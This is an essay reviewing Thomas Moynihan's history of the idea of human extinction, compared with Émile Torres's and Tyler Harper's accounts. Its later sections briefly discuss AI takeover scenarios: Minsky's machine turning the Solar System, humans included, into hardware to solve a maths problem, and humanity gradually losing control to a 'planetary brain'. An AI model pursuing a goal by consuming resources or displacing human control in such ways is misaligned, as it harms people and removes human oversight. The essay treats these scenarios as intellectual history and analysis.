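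If the word really is missing, that is a serious fault in a history of this subject. Moynihan himself notes that after Darwin the fear of degeneration eclipsed the fear of extinction. Eugenicists built a movement on that fear, and some of them thought degeneration would end in extinction. They saw other people's children as a threat from which humanity had to be saved. Readers who know Haldane and Stapledon only as far-sighted defenders of the species will misunderstand what they were proposing.

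Harper overstates how much of the movement was about extinction, though. The statistician Ronald Fisher and Charles Darwin's son Leonard wrote about the decay or collapse of civilisation, and the doctor Charles Bond, who compared the "feeble" poor to cancer cells, wrote about "race survival", none of which is the same as the end of the species.

Harper also concludes that Moynihan wants to rehabilitate eugenic ideas, because the book recommends "the path of bioenhancement". This doesn't follow, since someone can want people to be free to enhance themselves and still oppose anyone deciding who may have children. Moynihan told FUTURES Podcast that calls in the 1950s and 1960s for sterilisation programmes in the developing world were "really nasty stuff". But he was talking about environmentalists worried about overpopulation, whose outlook he already disliked. Equally blunt criticism of Haldane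 would be stronger evidence against Harper's conclusion.

Harper also charges that Moynihan shares the techno-optimism of the space entrepreneurs he attacked in the Guardian. He quotes the statement in *X-Risk* that we must "leave Earth and our evolutionary past behind". Moynihan's FUTURES Podcast interview largely supports this charge. He said that the galaxy is at present "a massive amount of wasted real estate" and that we are almost obliged to go out and fix it. This is odd from a historian who traces so many errors to the dislike of waste. He could answer that Buffon and Halley used that feeling as evidence that other places were inhabited, whereas he uses it as a reason to inhabit them. He also said that other species have value in themselves and that we should protect the Earth as well. So he agrees with the entrepreneurs that humanity should settle space, but not that this excuses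 neglecting the Earth.

Harper once sat on a panel with Moynihan, found him thoughtful and modest, and doesn't think he is a villain. He points out that Haldane was a staunch anti-imperialist and that Huxley campaigned against Nazi eugenics. He calls the aim of preventing extinction laudable, but wants anyone who cites these men in support of it to give their whole record.

### Torres's rival history

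Émile P. Torres knows the cause from the inside. Torres (2026), in *The Media Is Failing Us*, describes belonging from 2009 to 2019 to the movement they now criticise, which includes many transhumanists and longtermists. Torres (2024), in *Human Extinction*, organises the history by "existential moods". An existential mood is a public mood that depends on what people assume about a few questions: whether humanity can die out at all, how likely that is, whether it could happen soon, whether it is inevitable in the end, and what could cause it. Torres sets out the dates in Salon's *We’re all gonna die!* (2023):

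- **Until the nineteenth century**, nearly everyone in the West assumed that humanity was indestructible.
- **From the 1850s**, extinction seemed possible and, because of heat death, inevitable in the long run.
- **From the mid-1950s**, people feared that humanity could kill itself at any time with hydrogen bombs.
- **From about 1990**, when a student found the crater left by the asteroid that killed the dinosaurs, scientists accepted that a natural disaster could do it too.
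- **Today**, people increasingly believe that the worst is still to come.

Torres and Moynihan agree about the long period of confidence and much of the reason for it. Torres's first example is the Greek philosopher Xenophanes, who knew of marine fossils on Malta and Paros and inferred that the Earth alternates between wet and dry ages. He thought that each wet age kills everyone and that humans return each time. Torres calls this "demographic extinction", in which the species disappears entirely but not necessarily forever, as opposed to "terminal extinction", which is permanent. Moynihan would say that Xenophanes had no concept of extinction, while Torres says he had a weak one, but they don't disagree about what Xenophanes believed.

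Moynihan and Torres disagree about what kept people from believing in permanent extinction. Moynihan stresses plenitude, while Torres gives more weight to Christianity, which taught that every human being has an immortal soul, so humanity must be immortal too. God's plan to reward the good and punish the wicked also required people to exist. On Torres's view, permanent extinction became thinkable in the nineteenth century, when educated people began to lose their faith, and the second law of thermodynamics then provided the first credible way it could happen.

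The contrast is less sharp in Torres's academic writing. In *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, Torres (2025) names two obstacles, Christianity and the Great Chain of Being, the belief that God made a complete hierarchy of creatures from which none can go missing. Lovejoy named his book after the chain and treated plenitude as one of its main components. Torres says that Cuvier and others demolished this belief in the early 1800s, which is very close to Moynihan's account of fossils.

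Neither Christianity nor plenitude alone explains why people didn't take human extinction seriously. Christianity can't account for Diderot, who had given it up by the 1760s and still expected humans to evolve again, or for Lucretius, who lived before it. Plenitude doesn't explain why the theologian Edward Nares denied human extinction decades after Cuvier had established that other species died out, and most churchgoers had probably never thought about plenitude. Plenitude is the better explanation for philosophers and naturalists, and Christianity for nearly everyone else. Fedorov shows that even a firm believer could take extinction seriously if he changed what he believed about God's plan.

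Torres's dates look too late for the first appearance of the idea. D'Holbach described permanent extinction in the 1770s, but Torres says in the Salon article that it first appeared in Western thought in the nineteenth century. Buffon based his cooling Earth on experiments, so it was also more than the hand-waving that Torres finds in scenarios before the 1850s. Torres's dates are more plausible for when the idea became common, though they may even be too early, since Wells was still complaining in an 1893 essay that people were too conceited to believe that humanity could die out.

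### What the discovery obliges people to do

Moynihan thinks that learning humanity could disappear makes us responsible for preventing it. Torres draws no such lesson from the history. Torres separates Going Extinct, the process, from Being Extinct, the state that follows. Nearly everyone agrees that a process that kills eight billion people would be terrible, but people disagree about whether the absence of humans afterwards would be a further loss. Those who hold what Torres calls an equivalence view think it would not, because nobody would be left to suffer from it. Those who hold a further-loss view think it would, and that it might be by far the worst part, because so many future people would never live. *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction* (Torres, 2025) adds a third camp, the pro-extinctionists. Torres's own position in *Human Extinction* is that our extinction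 would be very bad under most circumstances, but that the outcome might, on balance, be good.

Further-loss views are older than the atomic bomb. In 1874 the philosopher Henry Sidgwick wrote that a universal refusal to have children would be "the greatest of conceivable crimes" from a utilitarian point of view. Nobody would have to die early in that case, so the crime must be the loss of future lives. But Sidgwick based this judgment on utilitarianism, not on geology or thermodynamics. Torres has the stronger argument on this point, because an equivalence theorist can accept every fact in Moynihan's history and still deny that Sidgwick was right.

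Torres also asks who counts as "humanity". In their terms, "final extinction" happens only if our species disappears forever and leaves no worthy successors. Stapledon's eighteen species avoid final extinction for two billion years, but *Homo sapiens* is the first of them and dies out early. People can say they oppose human extinction whether they want our species to survive or would be happy for it to give way to a better one. Moynihan tends to obscure this disagreement when he praises the writers of the 1920s and 1930s.

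In the September 2026 essay *Every Day Feels Like a Funeral*, Torres applied the idea of existential moods to "AI doomerism", the fear that artificial intelligence will destroy humanity. The title is a remark a political scientist made to Torres around 2017. Torres thinks things have become worse since then, at an accelerating rate. In Salon, they had already named AI as a main source of the present dread, alongside climate change, and cited a survey in which 55 per cent of respondents were somewhat or very worried that AI could threaten the human race. Fear of AI therefore belongs to a mood that predates it. The scheme describes people's fears without establishing whether they are justified.

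### What would settle the date

Moynihan and Torres are partly dating different things, the first appearance of the idea of human extinction and its spread. One clear passage is enough to date the first appearance, and d'Holbach's favours Moynihan unless an earlier one turns up. To find out when the idea became common, one would need to read what ordinary educated people wrote, such as reviews of Shelley's novel, sermons, letters, and newspaper reports of the comet scares of 1773 and the 1830s. An astronomer's calculation set off the Paris panic of 1773, but if the frightened Parisians were expecting the Last Judgement, their panic is weak evidence that they had the idea of extinction.

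It is harder to establish why people came to accept that humanity could end for good, because belief in plenitude and Christian belief weakened at roughly the same time. One could classify writers who discussed the end of humanity between about 1750 and 1900 by whether they were Christians and whether they thought lost species would return. Moynihan would be right to put plenitude first if Christians who had stopped expecting species to return usually accepted that humanity could end for good, while Torres would be right about Christianity if they usually denied it until they lost their faith. Diderot, Nares and Fedorov already support different answers, so the sample would need to include more than a few famous writers.

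## Since 1945: nuclear weapons, artificial intelligence and his later work

### The bomb and the silent sky

By 1945 writers had been imagining human extinction for more than a century, but no government had had to make a decision about it. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller feared that a fission bomb might ignite the atmosphere and kill everything on Earth. The American bomb project went ahead anyway, though Moynihan notes that scientists later concluded that more research had been needed to rule this out for certain. In 1950 the physicist Leo Szilard suggested that someone could build a cobalt bomb capable of killing everyone on the planet. Moynihan starts the last of his four periods around this time because extinction had become a policy issue.

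Nuclear physics had also shown that humanity had a much longer future to lose. Victorian physicists thought the Sun shone by slowly collapsing under its own weight, and in 1892 the astronomer Robert Ball estimated that it had already used up four-fifths of its energy. Then Marie Curie showed that radium gives off heat without cooling down. In his 2026 book on contingency, Moynihan describes how quickly the forecasts grew. George Darwin thought in 1903 that the timescale might have to be multiplied by ten or twenty, and by 1920 Arthur Eddington estimated that the Sun would last another 15 billion years. People now seemed to be living near the beginning of the Earth's history rather than near its end, as they had thought. The geologist Thomas Chamberlin soon concluded that people ought to consider the more distant consequences of their actions.

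The old, comforting belief that others elsewhere would carry on if humanity died out took longer to fade. In 1929 the physicist Robert Millikan still wrote that on some Earth, "it matters not which", the development of man might be continuing billions of years from now. Arthur Koestler suspected in 1953 that people had become curious about life on other stars because they half expected the hydrogen bomb to destroy humanity. Millikan's hope depended on a universe without beginning or end, in which anything possible has endless chances to happen. Once astronomers accepted the Big Bang, they had to give up the endless past. The anthropologist Loren Eiseley wrote in 1953 that "the same hands will never twice build the golden cities of this world".

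This argument is weaker than Moynihan suggests. A universe with a beginning can still be infinite in space, and cosmologists don't know whether ours is. If it is, there may well be copies of the Earth too far away for us ever to see. Moynihan concedes that people can still look for such comforts in multiverses. He can still safely claim that nobody within reach would replace us.

In 1950 Enrico Fermi asked why, if other civilisations exist, we see no sign of them. Radio astronomers began searching around 1960, and some hoped that an older civilisation would send us a "short-cut to wisdom" for surviving the nuclear age, but they heard nothing. Moynihan suggests that either something prevents life from spreading beyond its home planet, perhaps because technological species don't last, or we are the first. Our own chances look worse if technological species usually destroy themselves. They may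 be fine if we are alone, but far more would then be lost if we died out.

The silence was weak evidence at first, since Frank Drake's original search listened to only two stars. Astronomers later began looking for Dyson spheres, which a civilisation might build even if it didn't want to talk to anyone, and they haven't found any. In Antikythera's lecture transcript *Planetary Sapience & Planetary Stupidity*, Moynihan also discusses the Polish novelist Stanisław Lem's idea that very advanced technology might work so closely with nature that we couldn't tell the two apart. In that case, we wouldn't notice other civilisations even if there were many of them.

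Even if the universe is otherwise empty, something like us might evolve again on Earth. Darwin thought so, writing in 1860 that if every vertebrate except the reptiles died, the reptiles would eventually become as highly developed as mammals, and "possibly more intellectual". Most of his followers believed that extinction removed the badly adapted, so they had little reason to fear it for themselves. In the 1980s, evidence accumulated that an asteroid had killed the dinosaurs. According to Moynihan, scientists came to see that a dominant animal could die out through bad luck, and that nothing humanlike might ever have appeared without the impact. The research also contributed to the first serious studies of nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks out the Sun.

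By then a few people were studying human extinction as a subject in its own right. Moynihan's timeline includes the physicist Brandon Carter, who used probability theory to estimate how many generations are still to come; Derek Parfit, who clarified in 1984 why the death of everyone would be uniquely bad; John Leslie, who wrote a landmark book in 1996 on the science and ethics of extinction; Nick Bostrom, who named existential risk in 2002; and Toby Ord, who published *The Precipice* in 2020. Moynihan gives some of the credit to the internet, which brought together scattered groups of people who cared about the far future.

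### Artificial intelligence in his timeline

AI gets only four entries in the timeline. The first is the start of serious research in the 1950s. In 1965 the British mathematician I.J. Good speculated that an AI could keep improving itself, causing an "intelligence explosion" that would leave us far behind. In 2000 Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, imagined a machine given the task of solving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. To get enough computing power, it might convert all the matter in the Solar System, including us, into hardware. The last entry is the boom in deep learning in the 2010s.

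The entries appear alongside others on nuclear weapons, nanotechnology and engineered viruses, so Moynihan treats AI as one more possible cause of omnicide. Grouping them this way implies a reply to people who dismiss the fear of AI as the Book of Revelation retold with computers. Minsky's machine has no ill will towards us and isn't punishing anyone, and no justice or new world follows to make up for our deaths.

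Moynihan's definition of extinction fits AI less well than it fits a plague. The definition requires a universe that carries on without any aim, but Minsky's machine has an aim. If such a machine were conscious and cared about things, some people would call it our successor and deny that everything of value had been lost.

In Big Think's *The philosophers who predicted “ultimate” forms of consciousness*, Moynihan shows that Victorian writers already disagreed about whether machine successors would be conscious. Samuel Butler suggested in *Erewhon* (1872) that machines might develop consciousness and take our place. In 1879 George Eliot imagined machines that would beat us because they lacked the burden of consciousness. They would run advanced economies and exchange complex commands, with "no consciousness there even to enjoy the silence". Moynihan comments, "A world of LLMs, perhaps", referring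 to the large language models behind chatbots. Eliot's future comes close to extinction in Moynihan's sense, though Butler's may not count as extinction.

The timeline omits Butler, Eliot and Benjamin Disraeli, who wrote in 1844 about machines making machines. It also omits most of the later work that made AI central to the study of existential risk, such as Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). In *The Precipice*, the last book on the timeline, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at about one in ten from AI and about one in a thousand from nuclear war. The timeline gives no indication that he considered AI the greater danger.

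### The planetary brain

In *Are We Accidentally Building A Planetary Brain?*, an essay for the magazine Noema, Moynihan looks at an older fear about machines. In April 1930 a London theatre put on *Brain*, a play by Lionel Britton in which humanity builds a mechanical brain in the Sahara. The brain outgrows the desert and does all the world's thinking, while people lose their independence and come to work like its neurons. Britton, a socialist with Stalinist sympathies, thought this future was good. In the last scene the brain, about to collide with a star, regrets that humanity didn't unite sooner. Most critics hated the play.

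The French novelist Gaston de Pawlowski had described something similar in 1912, but as a disaster that nobody sets out to build. People cooperate and make machines for their own purposes. Gradually the whole system of exchange becomes a kind of organism, which Moynihan calls "a planetary cuckoo", and people end up working to keep it running without noticing the change. The organism takes over the world without being conscious, so it can't enjoy its victory.

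The essay's most useful idea for thinking about AI is that humans could lose control step by step, even if no machine is hostile and nobody decides to hand it over. Pawlowski's humans don't go extinct, but they lose their future for good, which would be an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense.

But the idea is Pawlowski's, and Moynihan himself claims much less. He writes that as AI systems spread, it becomes "a live question" whether individual humans can remain the driving force of history forever. He doesn't say how likely they are to lose that role, or how it would happen.

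He argues mainly by analogy with biology. The mitochondria in our cells descend from free-living bacteria. Worker ants have lost their wings and fertility, and naked mole rats have tiny brains for rodents of their size, though their colonies do impressive things. In each case a larger whole benefited from parts that gave up their independence. But natural selection produced ants by favouring some colonies over others, and there is only one global civilisation, so nothing selects among planetary brains. Competition between companies or countries might have a similar effect, if those that left more decisions to machines kept beating those that didn't. Moynihan would need such an argument to turn his live question into a forecast.

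Moynihan also explains why so many people once welcomed a world brain. On a voyage that began in 1838, the American geologist James Dwight Dana studied crustaceans. He noticed that several lineages had separately evolved into crabs, with a large head region and a small abdomen tucked underneath, and concluded that all evolution tends "headward", towards bigger brains. His theory made the feature he most admired in humans the goal of nature. Darwin dismissed it as "madness", but it became popular. When engineers laid telegraph cables under the Atlantic, people compared them to nerves, and the planet seemed to be growing a brain of its own.

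The Russian mineralogist Vladimir Vernadsky took up Dana's theory and argued that human thought was becoming a new layer of the Earth, the "noosphere". In the 1920s he had asked whether atomic energy would lead humanity to destroy itself. By 1943 he had decided that such fears were overblown, because the noosphere was the product of the whole of evolution and "not a contingent phenomenon". In 1935 his friend Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit, considered microbes, sterility and war as possible causes of human extinction and wrote, in a passage quoted in the Antikythera lecture, "we can be sure they will not happen". Both men relied on progress to rule out extinction, as earlier thinkers had relied on plenitude.

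Moynihan writes that he doesn't want humans to end up like mitochondria, but he also finds it chauvinistic to assume that the human individual is the final form of agency. He firmly rejects authoritarian rule and thinks that many small errors may be easier to bear than one world brain acting on its own ignorance. He mentions "planetary subsidiarity" as an alternative, in which the lowest workable level of government holds each power. But in an interview about the essay's theme with RNZ (2025), New Zealand's public broadcaster, he described humanity's common knowledge as a strength and a kind of "global brain".

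### From extinction to contingency

Moynihan's recent work is less about extinction than about contingency, the fact that events could have gone differently, with lasting effects on everything that follows. His biography at the New Centre, an online school, already lists extinction under "previous writings".

His 2026 book borrows from physics the distinction between ergodic and non-ergodic systems. An ergodic system keeps returning to all its possible states. If you keep shuffling a deck of cards, any order will eventually come up again. A non-ergodic system can enter a state it never leaves, which Moynihan calls an absorbing state. A gambler who has lost all his money, and can't borrow any, can't win it back. Extinction is an absorbing state for a species. People who believed in plenitude thought the world was like the deck of cards, but on Moynihan's account science has gradually shown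 that it is more like the gambler's situation.

He calls the wider lesson "Deep Possibility", meaning that far more is possible than will ever happen. For example, the biologist David Raup used a computer to map all the shapes that snail shells could take, and found that real shells fill only a small part of the range. Moynihan compares computer simulation to the telescope because both let people see what they previously couldn't. He is much more positive about computers here than in the Noema essay.

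The book also softens the claim that extinction was once unthinkable. Moynihan now writes that, before there were telescopes or a worldwide fossil record, the evidence didn't settle whether lost things return, and people could legitimately assume they do. This is more plausible, since Aristotle and Lucretius were then reasonable people with too little evidence, and Moynihan no longer needs to show that they were incapable of conceiving of extinction. But it also makes the story end much later, because the assumption that something intelligent would evolve again survived until the 1980s. D'Holbach was therefore right two centuries before anyone had good evidence for his view.

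Moynihan has also become more critical of the belief in progress. His 2023 essay *Don't Denigrate The Dinosaurs* opens with Greenpeace celebrating the end of nuclear power in Germany with a sculpture of a dead tyrannosaur, as if the dinosaurs had been a failed technology. In the 2026 book he quotes an artist who in 1946 called dinosaurs "slow-moving dunces". The belief that only failures die out implies that a successful species has nothing to worry about. Moynihan adds that scientists from Darwin onwards used the same belief to excuse humans for wiping out other animals.

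He applies this criticism to AI in the Big Think essay on consciousness, where he disputes the claim that superintelligent machines will spread sentience through the universe. He argues that evolution has no built-in direction and that "we aren't heading anywhere, inevitably at least". He is right that nature doesn't guarantee such a future, but companies are deliberately trying to build more capable machines, and their success doesn't depend on evolution.

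The Antikythera lecture collects bad ideas for improving the planet. In 1856 the Belgian chemist Cornellie-Jean Koene, who had a stake in industry, recommended burning more sulphur to disinfect city air, and his audience applauded. In 1927 the American engineer William Abbott proposed setting fire to underground coal seams and letting them burn day and night so that the carbon dioxide would warm the polar regions. The same year the Soviet physicist Boris Weinberg imagined a utopia in which a future government drained the oceans to make room for 280 billion people.

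Moynihan finds this encouraging, because people who have corrected such large errors at least have the potential to correct today's. But these errors were easy to correct. Nobody drained the oceans, and later scientists could see that draining them was a terrible idea. The record of corrected mistakes can't include one that killed everybody, so we can learn little from it about how well we would handle a mistake of that kind.

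Moynihan makes a similar point in *“Mirror life” and the recurring nightmare of scientific apocalypse*, a Big Think essay he updated in September 2025. Many biological molecules come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and all known life uses the same form of each. In 2024 a group of prominent scientists warned that biologists might eventually create bacteria from the opposite forms. Such bacteria might evade many of our immune defences and spread through ecosystems. Moynihan compares this with earlier fears that electric furnaces or the first subatomic experiments might ignite the atmosphere, that a new form of ice might freeze the oceans, and that particle colliders might produce black holes. He thinks we shouldn't take comfort from the fact that none of these disasters happened. In 1874 the economist W.S. Jevons imagined creatures living happily for ages in an atmosphere of inflammable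 gas because nobody had yet made a spark.

Jevons's story shows why a run of false alarms doesn't prove that we are safe. It doesn't help us decide which alarm to believe, and for mirror life we have to judge that from biology. Torres says an existential mood includes people's beliefs about whether we have found every way humanity could die out, and Moynihan clearly thinks we haven't.

Moynihan's own belief in progress is strongest when he writes about space. Weinberg called the oceans useless for habitation, and Moynihan thinks much the same of an empty galaxy. At the end of the 2026 book, he suggests that life might one day change the cosmos from a sterile state into "something richer, more vibrant". He can answer the comparison with Weinberg by pointing out that the oceans are full of living things, whereas most of space, as far as we know, isn't. That difference is important, but he gives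 the idea only one paragraph, and readers who have just finished his history of grand plans may want a longer discussion.

### Moynihan and longtermism

Moynihan's history helps to explain why longtermism appeared so late. Giving the far future priority makes sense only if the future is likely to be long, our actions now can change it permanently, and nothing will restore what we lose. Hardly anyone had good reason to believe all three before the twentieth century. Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that background assumptions affect what people think they should do as well as what they think the world is like, and that earlier people were no less intelligent than us.

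This explains the timing but does not show that longtermists are right. They also need a moral premise, such as Sidgwick's view that the loss of future lives is itself a great wrong.

Contingency also poses a problem for longtermists. Moynihan quotes the science writer Grant Allen, who wrote in 1886 that whatever we do has distant effects "whose very existence we never counted upon". If so, people who want to improve the world ten thousand years from now can rarely know which actions would help. Extinction is an exception, because we know it would be permanent. Contingency is therefore a much better argument for preventing extinction than for more detailed plans for the far future.

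Organisations that study existential risk have given Moynihan a grant and posts, so it is fair to ask how well he can judge them. His timeline leads up to books by Bostrom and Ord, whose institute he worked with. In a note to the 2026 book, he writes that he is giving past thinkers a continuity they couldn't have seen, a method he takes from the philosopher Robert Brandom. He is open about this, but the method makes it easy to neglect whatever doesn't lead to the present. Tyler Harper's complaint about eugenics is an example.

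On the other hand, much of what he finds should make longtermists uncomfortable. Koene, Vernadsky and Weinberg were clever and held confident views about the long-term future, but they were badly wrong. According to Moynihan's Cambridge profile, one reason to study such changes of view is to assess what we might be missing today. That question applies to longtermists as much as to anyone, but he seldom puts it to them directly, and most of the people he criticises died long ago.

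Moynihan's closeness to the field probably affects his conclusions more than his facts. Even Torres, a hostile critic of the movement, agrees with him about the long period of confidence, so he is a fairly safe guide to what people once believed. On whether today's researchers are right about the future, readers would benefit from also hearing from someone with less invested in the answer.
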